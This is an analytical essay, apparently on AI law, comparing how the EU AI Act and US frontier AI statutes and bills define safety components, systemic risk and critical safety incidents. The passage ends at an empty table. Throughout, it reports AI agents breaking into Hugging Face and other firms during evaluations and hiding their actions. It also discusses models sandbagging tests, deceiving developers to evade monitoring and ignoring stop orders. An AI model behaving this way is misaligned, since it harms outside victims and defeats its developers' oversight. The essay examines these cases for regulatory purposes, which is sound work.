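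Ng is right that safety depends on use, as safety engineers also say. But some AI systems are more like the aeroplane than the laptop. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in an internal OpenAI evaluation, so a careless customer was not to blame. "Responsible" can't replace "safety" because it describes how people behave, and a responsible developer can still build a system that hurts someone. "Alignment" can't replace it either, because, as Khlaaf argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a system can do what its makers intended and still cause harm.

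### A research field and a statute

The best concept for organising a research field may not be the best one for a statute. Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend the Safety Conception to policymakers as well as researchers, but their reasons concern which research to support and which experts to consult. A legislature also has to decide what people must do and what happens if they don't.

A research field can manage with vague boundaries. If a conference accepts a paper that has little to do with safety, people who aren't interested can skip the talk. If it rejects a relevant one, the researchers can submit it elsewhere.

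Mistakes in a statute have worse consequences. Suppose a legislature used the Safety Conception to require every developer to reduce harm from its AI systems. A small company that sells hiring software wouldn't know how much reduction was enough, or whether it also had to test for help with bioweapons. An inspector who specialised in discrimination might have to judge whether a model was deceiving its testers. The legislature would need to name particular harms, thresholds and duties before anyone could follow the law.

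A definition that works in a statute can also be a poor guide for research. Under SB 1047, a company could have used the $500 million threshold to determine which cyberattacks on critical infrastructure were costly enough to count. But it would make no sense for researchers to ignore an attack that cost $499 million, since the same weakness might allow a worse one later.

Albergotti argues that no single agency could deal with every effect of AI. This is a good reason to assign different harms to different regulators, but it doesn't show that researchers should study them separately. The main risk of narrow statutes is that they will leave some harms uncovered. A law about catastrophes wouldn't cover a hate-speech filter that silences speakers of African American English, and a discrimination law written for employers and landlords might not either. Researchers who study all kinds of harm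 are more likely to notice such gaps and tell legislators.

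## How the EU AI Act separates product safety from systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act covers dangerous machinery, discrimination and loss of control in a single statute, but mostly under different names. Article 3 contains about 70 definitions, including one of "risk" that is similar to the one engineers use, but it doesn't define "safety" or "harm". Lawmakers used "safety" in narrower terms such as *safety component*, which applies to parts of products and AI systems. They chose the term *systemic risk* for the large-scale dangers of the most capable general-purpose models.

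The two terms entered the Act at different stages. In 2021 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed to regulate AI systems according to the risks they pose. *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by the European Parliament's research service, records that the Parliament and the member states later added a chapter on general-purpose models, which the Act regulates according to their capabilities.

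### One of three protected interests

The older part of the Act builds on product-safety law. Before a company can sell a lift, a toy or a gas boiler in the EU, it must show that the product meets the requirements for its type. Manufacturers can often check simple products themselves, but riskier ones generally need a *third-party conformity assessment* by an independent body.

The AI Act adds to these product laws without replacing them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that an AI system counts as *high-risk* under this part of the Act if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and that product requires a third-party assessment. The system's provider, usually the company that develops it and sells it under its own name, must manage the system's risks, check the quality of its training data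 and document how it works.

An AI system can also be high-risk because of what people use it for. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan. These systems rarely injure anyone, but the Act protects "health, safety and fundamental rights", and discrimination threatens those rights. A biased hiring system can therefore be high-risk without being a safety component.

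This arrangement avoids part of the dispute over whether safety should include social harms. Sellers of hiring software face many of the same requirements as sellers of software for lifts, even though the Act doesn't classify discrimination as a safety problem.

The same technical fault can threaten more than one of these interests. If a diagnostic tool misses skin cancer more often in patients with darker skin, its bias is both a danger to health and a form of discrimination. The Act also covers some psychological harm. In its draft guidelines, the Commission includes trauma that significantly affects someone's ability to carry out ordinary activities, but not inconvenience or damage to a reputation. This definition is close to the baseline Fearnley and Habli took from safety science, and much narrower than the proposals to test chatbots for their effects on users' moods.

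### Two ways to be a safety component

Under the Act, a component of a product or AI system is a safety component if it fulfils a "safety function" or if its failure endangers "the health and safety of persons or property". The second condition can cover components whose purpose is not safety.

The original AI Act didn't define "safety function". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which came into force on 27 July 2026, added that a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. It didn't change the other part of the definition of a safety component, which covers components whose failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of people or property.

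According to Recital 7 of the amending regulation, lawmakers changed the definition of "safety component" because they thought the old one was too unclear for providers to tell whether their systems qualified. They also worried that it could cause systems to be classified as high-risk when the danger didn't justify it. Under the recital, the provider determines the intended purpose, and an AI system doesn't have a safety function merely because it is part of a regulated product.

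The European Union also added three paragraphs to Article 6, which sets the conditions for high-risk systems:

- Paragraph 1a excludes AI systems used solely for "non-safety related aspects" of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control.
- Paragraph 1b brings a system back in if its failure "would endanger health and safety".
- Paragraph 1c concerns the third-party assessment. If a product needs one only because of other risks, such as radio interference that threatens nobody's health or safety, the assessment doesn't count towards making its AI high-risk.

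Members of the European Parliament adopted the amendments by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the Parliament's summary of the vote, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The change to the definition was probably smaller than the debate might suggest, because the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 had already interpreted the old definition in almost the same words. But SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out that such guidelines aren't binding, even in their final form, and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. The amendment made the Commission's reading of "safety function" part of the law.

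The new definition is already in force, but the main requirements for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. If a model is already on the market by then, the company can generally keep selling it without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. This would cover a lift-door system whose first unit is sold in July 2028.

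### A camera, a lift, a car and a toy

The Commission's draft guidelines include examples of both limbs. In the table, the last column takes account of changes made in July.

| AI system | Is its purpose to prevent harm? | Could its failure endanger people? | Rules for high-risk AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera that stops a robot when someone enters its enclosure | Yes | Yes, if nothing else would stop the robot | Machinery law, by August 2028 |
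| Software that times lift doors and detects obstacles | No, if its purpose is efficiency | Yes, a door could injure someone | The AI Act, from August 2028 |
| Lane assistance in a car | No, if its purpose is a better user experience | Yes, it could steer into another car | Vehicle law, as lawmakers update it |
| Music recommendations in a toy | No | No | None |

The camera would have protected the worker who stepped into a robot's enclosure to clear a jam. It is a safety component because its provider intends it to prevent injuries. The lift and car systems show why the Act's definition must also cover components whose failure would endanger people. Their providers might describe them as ways to save time or make driving more pleasant, but their failure could still hurt people.

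The Commission's view of the lift is debatable. Detecting an obstacle between closing doors looks like a safety function, since the obstacle may be a passenger's arm. A court could decide that obstacle detection was part of the system's purpose, even if the provider mainly advertised shorter waiting times. The answer doesn't affect the outcome for this lift, because the failure limb covers the system anyway.

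The toy's AI system is not a safety component under either part of the definition, because a bad recommendation only means that a child hears the wrong song. If the system also controlled the volume, it could count as one, since a fault might damage the child's hearing. The Commission makes a similar distinction for gas appliances. Software that adjusts combustion to save fuel is a safety component if a fault could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide, but software that only learns when a family likes the heating on is not.

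A European Commission guidance page gives the same four examples. It quotes the definition without the July addition, so it may predate the amendment. The examples would probably be classified the same way under the new wording. Paragraph 1b keeps lane assistance within the definition if a fault would endanger people, even though "user assistance" is now on the list of exclusions.

The change to machinery law mattered more for the robot camera. The European Union moved machinery to a group of products, including cars and aircraft, to which most of the Act's high-risk requirements don't apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

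*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) criticises this change. It gives the hypothetical example of a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind a stack of boxes. Manufacturers can follow technical standards during the transition, but Ståhl and Romani object that standards can't create protections the law doesn't guarantee. They also warn that narrowing the definition of "safety component" any further could exclude AI-supported braking.

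The forklift's brakes are still a safety component under the amended definition because they are meant to prevent collisions. The wait until August 2028 is no longer than it is for AI in lifts. But if the Commission misses its deadline, lift passengers will have AI-specific protections that forklift drivers lack.

### Whether a provider can avoid the label

Because providers determine the intended purpose, they may be tempted to describe a safety feature as a convenience. Article 3 of the Act makes this harder by defining the intended purpose through advertisements, sales statements and technical documentation as well as the instruction manual. For example, a company that tells factory managers its camera prevents accidents can't easily claim to regulators that it only improves productivity.

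A company that describes the camera consistently has more freedom. If it presents the camera only as a way to avoid stoppages, because a robot that slows down when someone approaches doesn't need restarting, the safety-function limb may not apply. The failure limb still applies if the camera is the only thing that stops the arm. In its draft guidelines, the Commission counts preventing a protective response as a way of endangering people. It also expects regulators to examine the system's design and the ways it can fail, over which the provider has less control than over its description of the camera.

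The camera is harder to classify when it is a backup. If the enclosure also has a gate that cuts the power when opened, a fault in the camera alone may endanger nobody, although the camera matters most when a worker props the gate open. A company that calls the camera a safety feature has made a safety component, while a competitor that sells an identical camera as a productivity tool may not have.

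How far the failure limb covers this depends partly on small differences in wording. The Commission's draft covers failures that "could" endanger people, if the possibility is more than theoretical, while the new paragraph 1b covers failures that "would" endanger them. A strict regulator could still argue that factories know gates get propped open, so a failed camera would endanger workers in ordinary use. A provider could reply that the gate is there to protect the workers. Until a court decides, the provider's description will matter most for backups and for monitoring tools, such as software that predicts when brakes will wear out. Customers may pay more for something sold as a safety feature, so providers have some reason to be candid.

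The amendment also leaves some doubt about whether danger to property alone makes a system a safety component. For example, an AI system might adjust the heating of a pressure vessel at an unstaffed site to save fuel. A fault could destroy the vessel but wouldn't hurt anyone. The definition in Article 3 includes danger to property, so the system seems to be a safety component. However, paragraph 1a excludes systems used only for non-safety aspects of performance, and paragraph 1b mentions health and safety but not property.

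One answer is that controlling a vessel that might burst is never a "non-safety" matter, so the exclusion doesn't apply. Recital 7 supports this reading because it refers to the safety of property as well as people. Lawmakers may have written paragraph 1b carelessly, but a provider has an argument to make. Engineering standards also differ on this point.

### Systemic risk

For general-purpose models, the Act defines systemic risk without reference to any particular product. It is a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must have a significant effect on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they harm, or could foreseeably harm, fundamental rights, safety, public health, public security or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread widely through the companies and products that rely on the model.

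*High-impact capabilities* are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Read literally, this definition could exclude an old model once newer ones overtook it, even if it was no less dangerous than before. In practice, regulators also consider the computing power used to train a model. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) gives the threshold as 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in California's vetoed SB 1047. Unlike SB 1047, the EU definition doesn't require mass casualties or a minimum amount of damage.

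The definition doesn't mention loss of control, but Recital 110 does. Recitals explain a law's purpose and help courts interpret it, but don't impose duties. Recital 110 draws on international discussions to list dangers that need attention, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves or train other models. It also says that a model's autonomy and access to tools affect the risk.

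However, systemic risk is broader than existential risk. The same recital covers major accidents, disinformation, harmful bias and threats to privacy. The largest event it describes is a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community", and it doesn't mention human extinction. Extinction would meet the definition because it would affect public health and society as a whole, but so would much smaller harms.

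The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closer to existential safety. Developers can sign this voluntary code to help show that they comply with the Act. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. According to AI Frontiers, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and Matthias Samwald chaired the drafting of the chapter.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that signatories must always assess four risks: loss of control, offensive cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They must also look for other systemic risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Early drafts put risks to fundamental rights on the compulsory list, but the drafters later moved them to this second group, partly because they thought companies building products on the models could address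 them better.

Developers who sign the code must identify a model's risks, estimate how likely and severe they are, and decide whether they are acceptable. If not, they must reduce the risks and repeat the assessment. They must therefore reduce the risk of loss of control to an acceptable level, using a procedure similar to the one engineers use for the risk of a pressure vessel bursting.

Unlike the vessel's engineer, though, the developer has no failure rate to rely on, and it first decides for itself what is acceptable. In November 2026, several campaign groups, researchers and members of the European Parliament asked EU leaders to improve their ability to check developers' claims. They complained that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

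### Deception without an injury

The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report *serious incidents*, and developers of models with systemic risk have a similar duty. *Article 3* defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to at least one of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to someone's health
- "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure
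- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The broken wrist in the robot's enclosure probably qualifies, if regulators regard it as serious harm to health. The model's deliberately poor performance on a cyberattack test does not, because it led to none of the results on the list. The words "directly or indirectly" would cover this deception only if it later led to one of them, for example because the developer released the model and someone used its hidden skill to attack a hospital.

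Regulators in other fields also collect reports of *precursor events*, such as near misses in aviation, which cause no injury but show that a serious accident has become more likely. The EU definition excludes these events, but California's frontier AI law counts some deception of developers as an incident even if it causes no harm.

The break-in at Hugging Face is harder to classify. OpenAI's agents aren't known to have injured anyone, and a machine learning company's systems probably aren't critical infrastructure. If the agents obtained personal data, though, the break-in may have breached data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. If they badly damaged the company's systems, it may have counted as serious harm to property. In either case, the break-in would be reportable because of its effect on the victim, and OpenAI's loss of control over its agents wouldn't be enough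 to make it so.

The Act may still require a developer to respond to deception that isn't a serious incident. If a model cheats on tests, that is evidence about loss of control, so a developer that has signed the code should include the cheating in its risk assessment. The Commission can also ask questions even if no one has been injured. Uuk reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

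The outcome of these inquiries is uncertain. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents at all. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market, so a developer could argue that it excludes an unreleased model in an internal test. But according to recital 110, systemic risks can arise throughout a model's life, and the agents' victims were outside the laboratory. If the exclusion covered every unreleased model, the Act would not apply at the stage when a developer might first lose control.

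On 6 December 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal investigations of agents that broke into Hugging Face and three other companies could begin that month and could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

### Where the two senses meet

The Act's obligations separate physical safety from loss of control fairly well. A company that makes lift doors doesn't have to consider loss of control, but the developer of a general-purpose model does, even before anyone builds the model into a physical product. The language separates the two less clearly, because "safety" is one of the interests in the definition of systemic risk and also appears in the title of the code's chapter on loss of control.

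The definition of a safety component in *Article 3* could cover some protections against catastrophe. For example, a filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make nerve gas appears to fit, because it is a component of an AI system and its purpose is to prevent risks to people's health. The filter still isn't high-risk under the product rules, because the chatbot isn't a lift, a toy or any other product they cover. Here the conditions in Article 6, rather than the definition of a safety component, separate the Act's rules on product safety from those on systemic risk.

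Both senses of safety can also apply when a company puts a general-purpose model in a physical product. Suppose such a model controls a robot arm, and the arm breaks a worker's wrist because the model did not follow an order to stop. The injury is a failure of physical safety and may also be a sign of a wider problem with control. National authorities would normally supervise the robot, while the Commission's AI Office would supervise the model, even if one company had made both.

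The robot's manufacturer would need information from the model's developer to work out what went wrong. For high-risk systems in products such as lifts, Article 25 requires a written agreement with the supplier that covers information, technical access and other help. This article no longer applies directly to machinery, and the European Union left it off the list of provisions that the Commission must reflect in the Machinery Regulation. Developers of general-purpose models must still, under a separate duty, give documentation to companies that build on their models. But documentation written before the accident may not explain why the model ignored the order, and the manufacturer might need access to the model itself to find out.

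## How American frontier AI laws define a safety incident

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, covers some deception that harms nobody, which the EU's list of serious incidents does not. But the state said that the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Earlier bills in California and New York would probably have covered the break-in.

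### How the definitions narrowed

State senator Scott Wiener wrote California's first attempt, SB 1047. Its central term was "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents, which the bill defined as events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. It listed four kinds:

- a model acting on its own in a way that no user had requested
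- the theft or escape of a model's *weights*, the numbers that a developer adjusts in training and that anyone needs to run the model
- a critical failure of the controls on a model
- unauthorised use of a model to cause critical harm or make it possible

Under the first three, a developer would have had to report an event even if it hurt nobody. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

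New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a very similar list. The act replaced the vague "mass casualties" with a threshold for critical harm of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Early drafts of SB 53, Wiener's second bill, used a similar threshold of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries.

Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047, new state bills focused more on making developers publish their safety plans and less on making them pay for harm. In July 2025, Wiener rewrote SB 53 along these lines, using recommendations from a group of experts that Newsom had convened (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers also weakened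 the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, with the casualty threshold set at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

New York then dropped its broader "safety incident" and moved towards California's wording. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would pass agreed changes separately, and she signed those changes on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein, lists the same four kinds of "critical safety incident" as California's law.

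| Text | Deaths or serious injuries | Damage | Must a developer report a loss of control that hurts nobody? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | "Mass casualties", with no figure | At least $500 million | Yes, if it increases the risk of critical harm |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | At least 100 | At least $1 billion | Yes, if it increases the risk of critical harm |
| SB 53, signed September 2025 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Only if the model also deceives its developer |
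| RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Only if the model also deceives its developer |

The casualty threshold fell, which made the laws stricter, while the damage threshold doubled. The change in reporting requirements (last column) has mattered more in practice. SB 1047 defined a harm and required reports of events that made it more likely, whereas SB 53 defines a risk and mostly requires reports of harm that has already happened.

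New York kept one stricter rule from the original RAISE Act. Once the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, developers there will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Both states' rules cover the same narrow set of events. In *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) call the differences between the two laws "minor but meaningful" and think the similarities matter more.

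Illinois became the third state with such a law when it enacted SB 315 in 2026. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* describes the bill as closely following the other two. According to the accounting firm KPMG, it also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they are complying.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing "catastrophic risk". AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the definition, which has four parts. The risk must be "foreseeable and material". The developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage or use of one, must "materially contribute" to the harm. The harm must exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage to property. And it must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

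- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

These three routes come from research on advanced AI. People who study misuse worry mainly about the first, and people who study alignment worry mainly about the third. The second could concern either group, because an agent might attack a power company on a criminal's orders or without anyone ordering it to. The legislature's findings refer to risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions", including hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Bengio and colleagues divide the risks in nearly the same way.

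The thresholds in SB 53 come from the older tradition of physical safety, in which engineers count deaths, injuries and property damage when they assess a pressure vessel. The law combines these harms with causes that concern existential safety researchers.

The combination covers disasters such as an engineered epidemic or human extinction, which would easily pass the threshold of 50 casualties. But SB 53 would not count a permanent loss of control as a catastrophe if it injured nobody and damaged no property. The "single incident" requirement also excludes the gradual loss of control that Paul Christiano describes.

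Counting casualties and dollars still makes sense, because a court can decide whether an explosion injured more than 50 people but would struggle to decide how much of humanity's future an event had destroyed. Developers also need to know in advance what to look for.

SB 53's definition gives a number of deaths but no numerical probability, only the words "foreseeable and material". Britain's workplace safety regulator also uses a figure of 50 deaths in its guideline for major industrial sites, but pairs it with a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year. A developer who thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that its model will help to kill 51 people can't tell from the text of SB 53 whether that risk is material. Under the law, developers decide much of this themselves by setting and publishing their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

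Three exclusions narrow the definition further. The first is for information that people can easily find elsewhere, so a model repeating a chemistry textbook would not count as a catastrophic risk. The second is for lawful activity by the federal government. If the US military lawfully used a frontier model in an operation that killed hundreds of people, the deaths would fall outside the definition. The third is for harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

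New York's definition of catastrophic risk may be circular. In Wiley Rein's summary, it covers a model that evades control only if the model does so "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". If the summary follows the statute exactly, the definition uses the term it defines. A court could probably resolve this by looking at the casualty and damage thresholds, but the added words would give a developer another reason to argue that an escape didn't count.

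### The four kinds of critical safety incident

Developers in California must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law lists four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer or user loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
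4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

If a foreign intelligence service stole a frontier model's weights, it could remove the safeguards and use the model for years. The developer would have to report the theft as a critical safety incident only if it led to an injury, and might never find out whether it had.

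The third kind has a much lower threshold than the second. Suppose a frontier model controls a robot arm and ignores an order to stop, and the arm breaks a worker's wrist. The developer would probably have to report it, because a broken wrist is a bodily injury and the clause has no minimum number of victims. SB 53 doesn't define "loss of control", so the developer might argue that the arm had malfunctioned. Still, a single injury could require a report, even though the theft of an entire model did not.

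Only the fourth kind requires no actual harm. It comes closest to existential safety and has the most conditions. The deception must be aimed at the developer rather than, say, a customer. It must also happen "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and show that the catastrophic risk has materially increased.

The exception for evaluations makes sense because researchers often tempt a model to lie so that they can study how it lies, and having to report every lie might discourage them. It is less clear whether the exception covers a model that deliberately underperforms on a test of its cyberattack skills, since the developer designed that test to measure hacking. If "this behavior" means deception, the exception doesn't apply and the developer may have to report the model. But the developer could argue that any safety test is partly designed to reveal problems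 like this one.

The last condition is harder to apply. SB 53 doesn't specify the baseline for "increased." A developer could compare the model with its predecessor, or with the developer's own risk estimate from before the deception. The developer would also have to explain how a false test result made 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage more likely. It could do so for the sandbagging model, because someone could use the hidden skill in a cyberattack. The case would be much weaker for a model that lied about whether it had finished a routine coding task.

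A developer that discovers an incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A model that had deceived its developer and was copying itself to other computers might need a faster response than many accidents, but the 24-hour rule would apply only if someone was at imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

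### Why the Hugging Face break-in didn't count

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the break-in of late July 2026 involved two models OpenAI was testing internally. SB 53 had been in force since January. If OpenAI trained these models with enough computing power for them to count as frontier models, the remaining question is whether the break-in was one of the four kinds of incident.

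It was not the first kind, because nobody is known to have died or been injured. That would be true even if the agents had reached the weights of another company's frontier model while inside Hugging Face, which hosts models for many developers.

The second kind comes closer to fitting. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, which are two of the three routes to a catastrophe. But the damage was apparently far below $1 billion. The more natural reading is that a risk of 50 casualties materialises only when there are 50 casualties, though a strict regulator could argue that the risk of a catastrophe had been real and that the smaller harm to Hugging Face resulted from it.

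The third kind covers loss of control, which is a fair description of what happened. The incident falls outside it only because the definition also requires death or bodily injury. If an agent had disrupted a hospital's computers and injured one patient, OpenAI would probably have had to file a report.

The remaining clause covers deception of the developer. The agents' attempt to hide what they had done might qualify, but not if they were hiding it only from Hugging Face. If they were also hiding it from OpenAI, the company could respond that they were in an evaluation at the time, but this is a weak defence unless OpenAI had designed the evaluation to find out whether they would deceive it. The company could also argue that the break-in didn't show a materially increased catastrophic risk. That is debatable too, since models that attack an outside company without orders have shown that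 they can follow one of the routes to catastrophe named in the law.

The first and third kinds clearly don't apply, the second almost certainly doesn't, and whether the fourth does depends on the details of the deception. Politico, which Constantin cites, found that the incident fell outside the disclosure and enforcement rules. OpenAI disclosed it anyway. A few days later, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes, which didn't trigger the law either.

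The gap probably isn't mainly due to OpenAI not having released the models, because SB 53 also covers internal use. The law requires the state's reporting form to record whether an incident involved internal use of a model. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and their published plans must deal with models that get around oversight. A developer that ignored its own plan would break the law even if no critical safety incident had occurred. A company could argue that testing a model is different from using it, but that argument would have been hard to make if the agents had injured someone.

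### Proposals to repair the California law

Wiener told Pho's newspaper, Mission Local, that Newsom should have accepted the original, broader bill, SB 1047. His argument is strong on the narrow question of reporting. The break-in would have fitted two of SB 1047's four kinds of incident, since the agents did something that no user had requested and OpenAI's controls had failed. The state would still have had to show that the break-in demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, but it wouldn't have had to wait for an injury. This doesn't establish that SB 1047 would have prevented the break-in, since a report filed within 72 hours informs officials of an escape only after it has happened.

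Newsom has since revived parts of the vetoed bill. On 18 September 2026, he ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The order returns to SB 1047's idea of a "kill switch", a way to shut down a dangerous model. It has experts consider such a mechanism, along with independent audits, but doesn't yet require one (CBS News, 2026, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*).

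OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but on 21 August it became the first major AI developer to ask California to strengthen the law. Constantin reports that OpenAI wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. The company would define such an incident as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wants stronger protections against models that get around a developer's internal security.

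This definition would cover what happened to Hugging Face, and the word "could" means that it would apply before any damage was done. But it fits that case so closely that it would exclude a model that escaped onto the internet and then did nothing to another company. It would also exclude a model that deceived only its own developer, unless the existing clause on deception applied. It might not cover an agent that deleted a hospital's records without reading them, because deleting information doesn't necessarily compromise its confidentiality.

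OpenAI's wording would also extend SB 53 beyond injuries and property damage to breaches of confidential information, which are traditionally a matter for computer security. That is a reasonable way to deal with agents that behave like intruders, but the law would still have no general rule for a loss of control that hurts nobody.

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify*, a report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues on how California should carry out SB 53. They call the law a "critical first step" and want the state to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. They expect incidents like the recent ones, in which models gained unauthorised access to outside databases, to become more frequent and more serious.

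Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also explain that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence about AI's dangers, because governments have to make rules before they know much about them and may be too late if they wait for certainty. The law is much less useful for that purpose if it doesn't require reports of escapes, which are some of the best evidence available. But incident reports are only one of its sources of evidence. The state also receives the risk assessments, and the law protects employees who report dangers.

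California may not correct the definition soon. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It can suggest that more companies report incidents, but the annual review doesn't require it to reconsider what counts as an incident. The Office of Emergency Services must start publishing yearly summaries of critical safety incidents in 2027. If it follows the state's interpretation, its summary for 2026 will leave out the break-in at Hugging Face.

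### Federal bills without the injury requirement

Members of Congress have started from California's wording and removed some of its limits. In July 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues from both parties (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). The bill's definition of catastrophic risk keeps the thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion, and adds help with cyber weapons to the first route. It also specifies that a fall in a company's share value doesn't count as property damage, a point SB 53 leaves open.

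The larger change is to the definition of a critical safety incident. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026) counts unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and "loss of control of such model" as incidents whether or not anyone gets hurt, while California's law requires actual harm in both cases. The clause on deception of the developer is almost the same as California's. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, didn't require actual harm either, but left out deception.

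The break-in at Hugging Face would probably count under this wording, because OpenAI lost control of its models and the clause has no other condition. But the bill doesn't define loss of control. Read loosely, the phrase might cover an agent that ignored a command for ten minutes and deleted a folder, and a regulator could receive thousands of such reports. If a court adopted the narrower meaning that Bengio and colleagues use, a developer that eventually shut its agents down could argue that it never lost control. A casualty threshold avoids this argument because an injury is much easier to establish than loss of control.

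Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that after the break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, an original sponsor of the bill, wanted to add language on keeping models contained. Such language would address the escape itself, whereas a reporting rule covers only what developers do afterwards.

The July bill also applies the engineers' idea of acceptable risk to advanced AI. A developer's precautions would be adequate if the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Independent organisations licensed by the government would judge whether the largest developers had met this standard.

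Simply comparing benefits and risks can allow dangers that safety regulators would normally reject. For example, a model might speed up medical research enough to save 10,000 lives a year, but have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of helping someone cause an epidemic that kills a million people. That risk amounts to 1,000 deaths a year on average, a tenth of the number of lives saved. Yet the epidemic is five times as likely as Britain's guideline allows for an industrial accident that kills 50 people, and it would kill 20,000 times as many. Someone could fairly defend the model, since banning it would also lead to deaths. But an official who applied the bill's test as written would compare only the totals, without considering who bears the risk or whether one disaster is worse than many separate deaths.

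### What would let the government step in

State laws mainly require developers to publish plans and report events. Federal lawmakers also want the government to be able to stop a model, and each proposal has a different trigger. By December 2026 Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, though Obernolte was not formally on the new version. Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy had published a draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). A separate bill from July 2026 would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) (Law360, *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*).

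| Proposal | Trigger | Government power |
|---|---|---|
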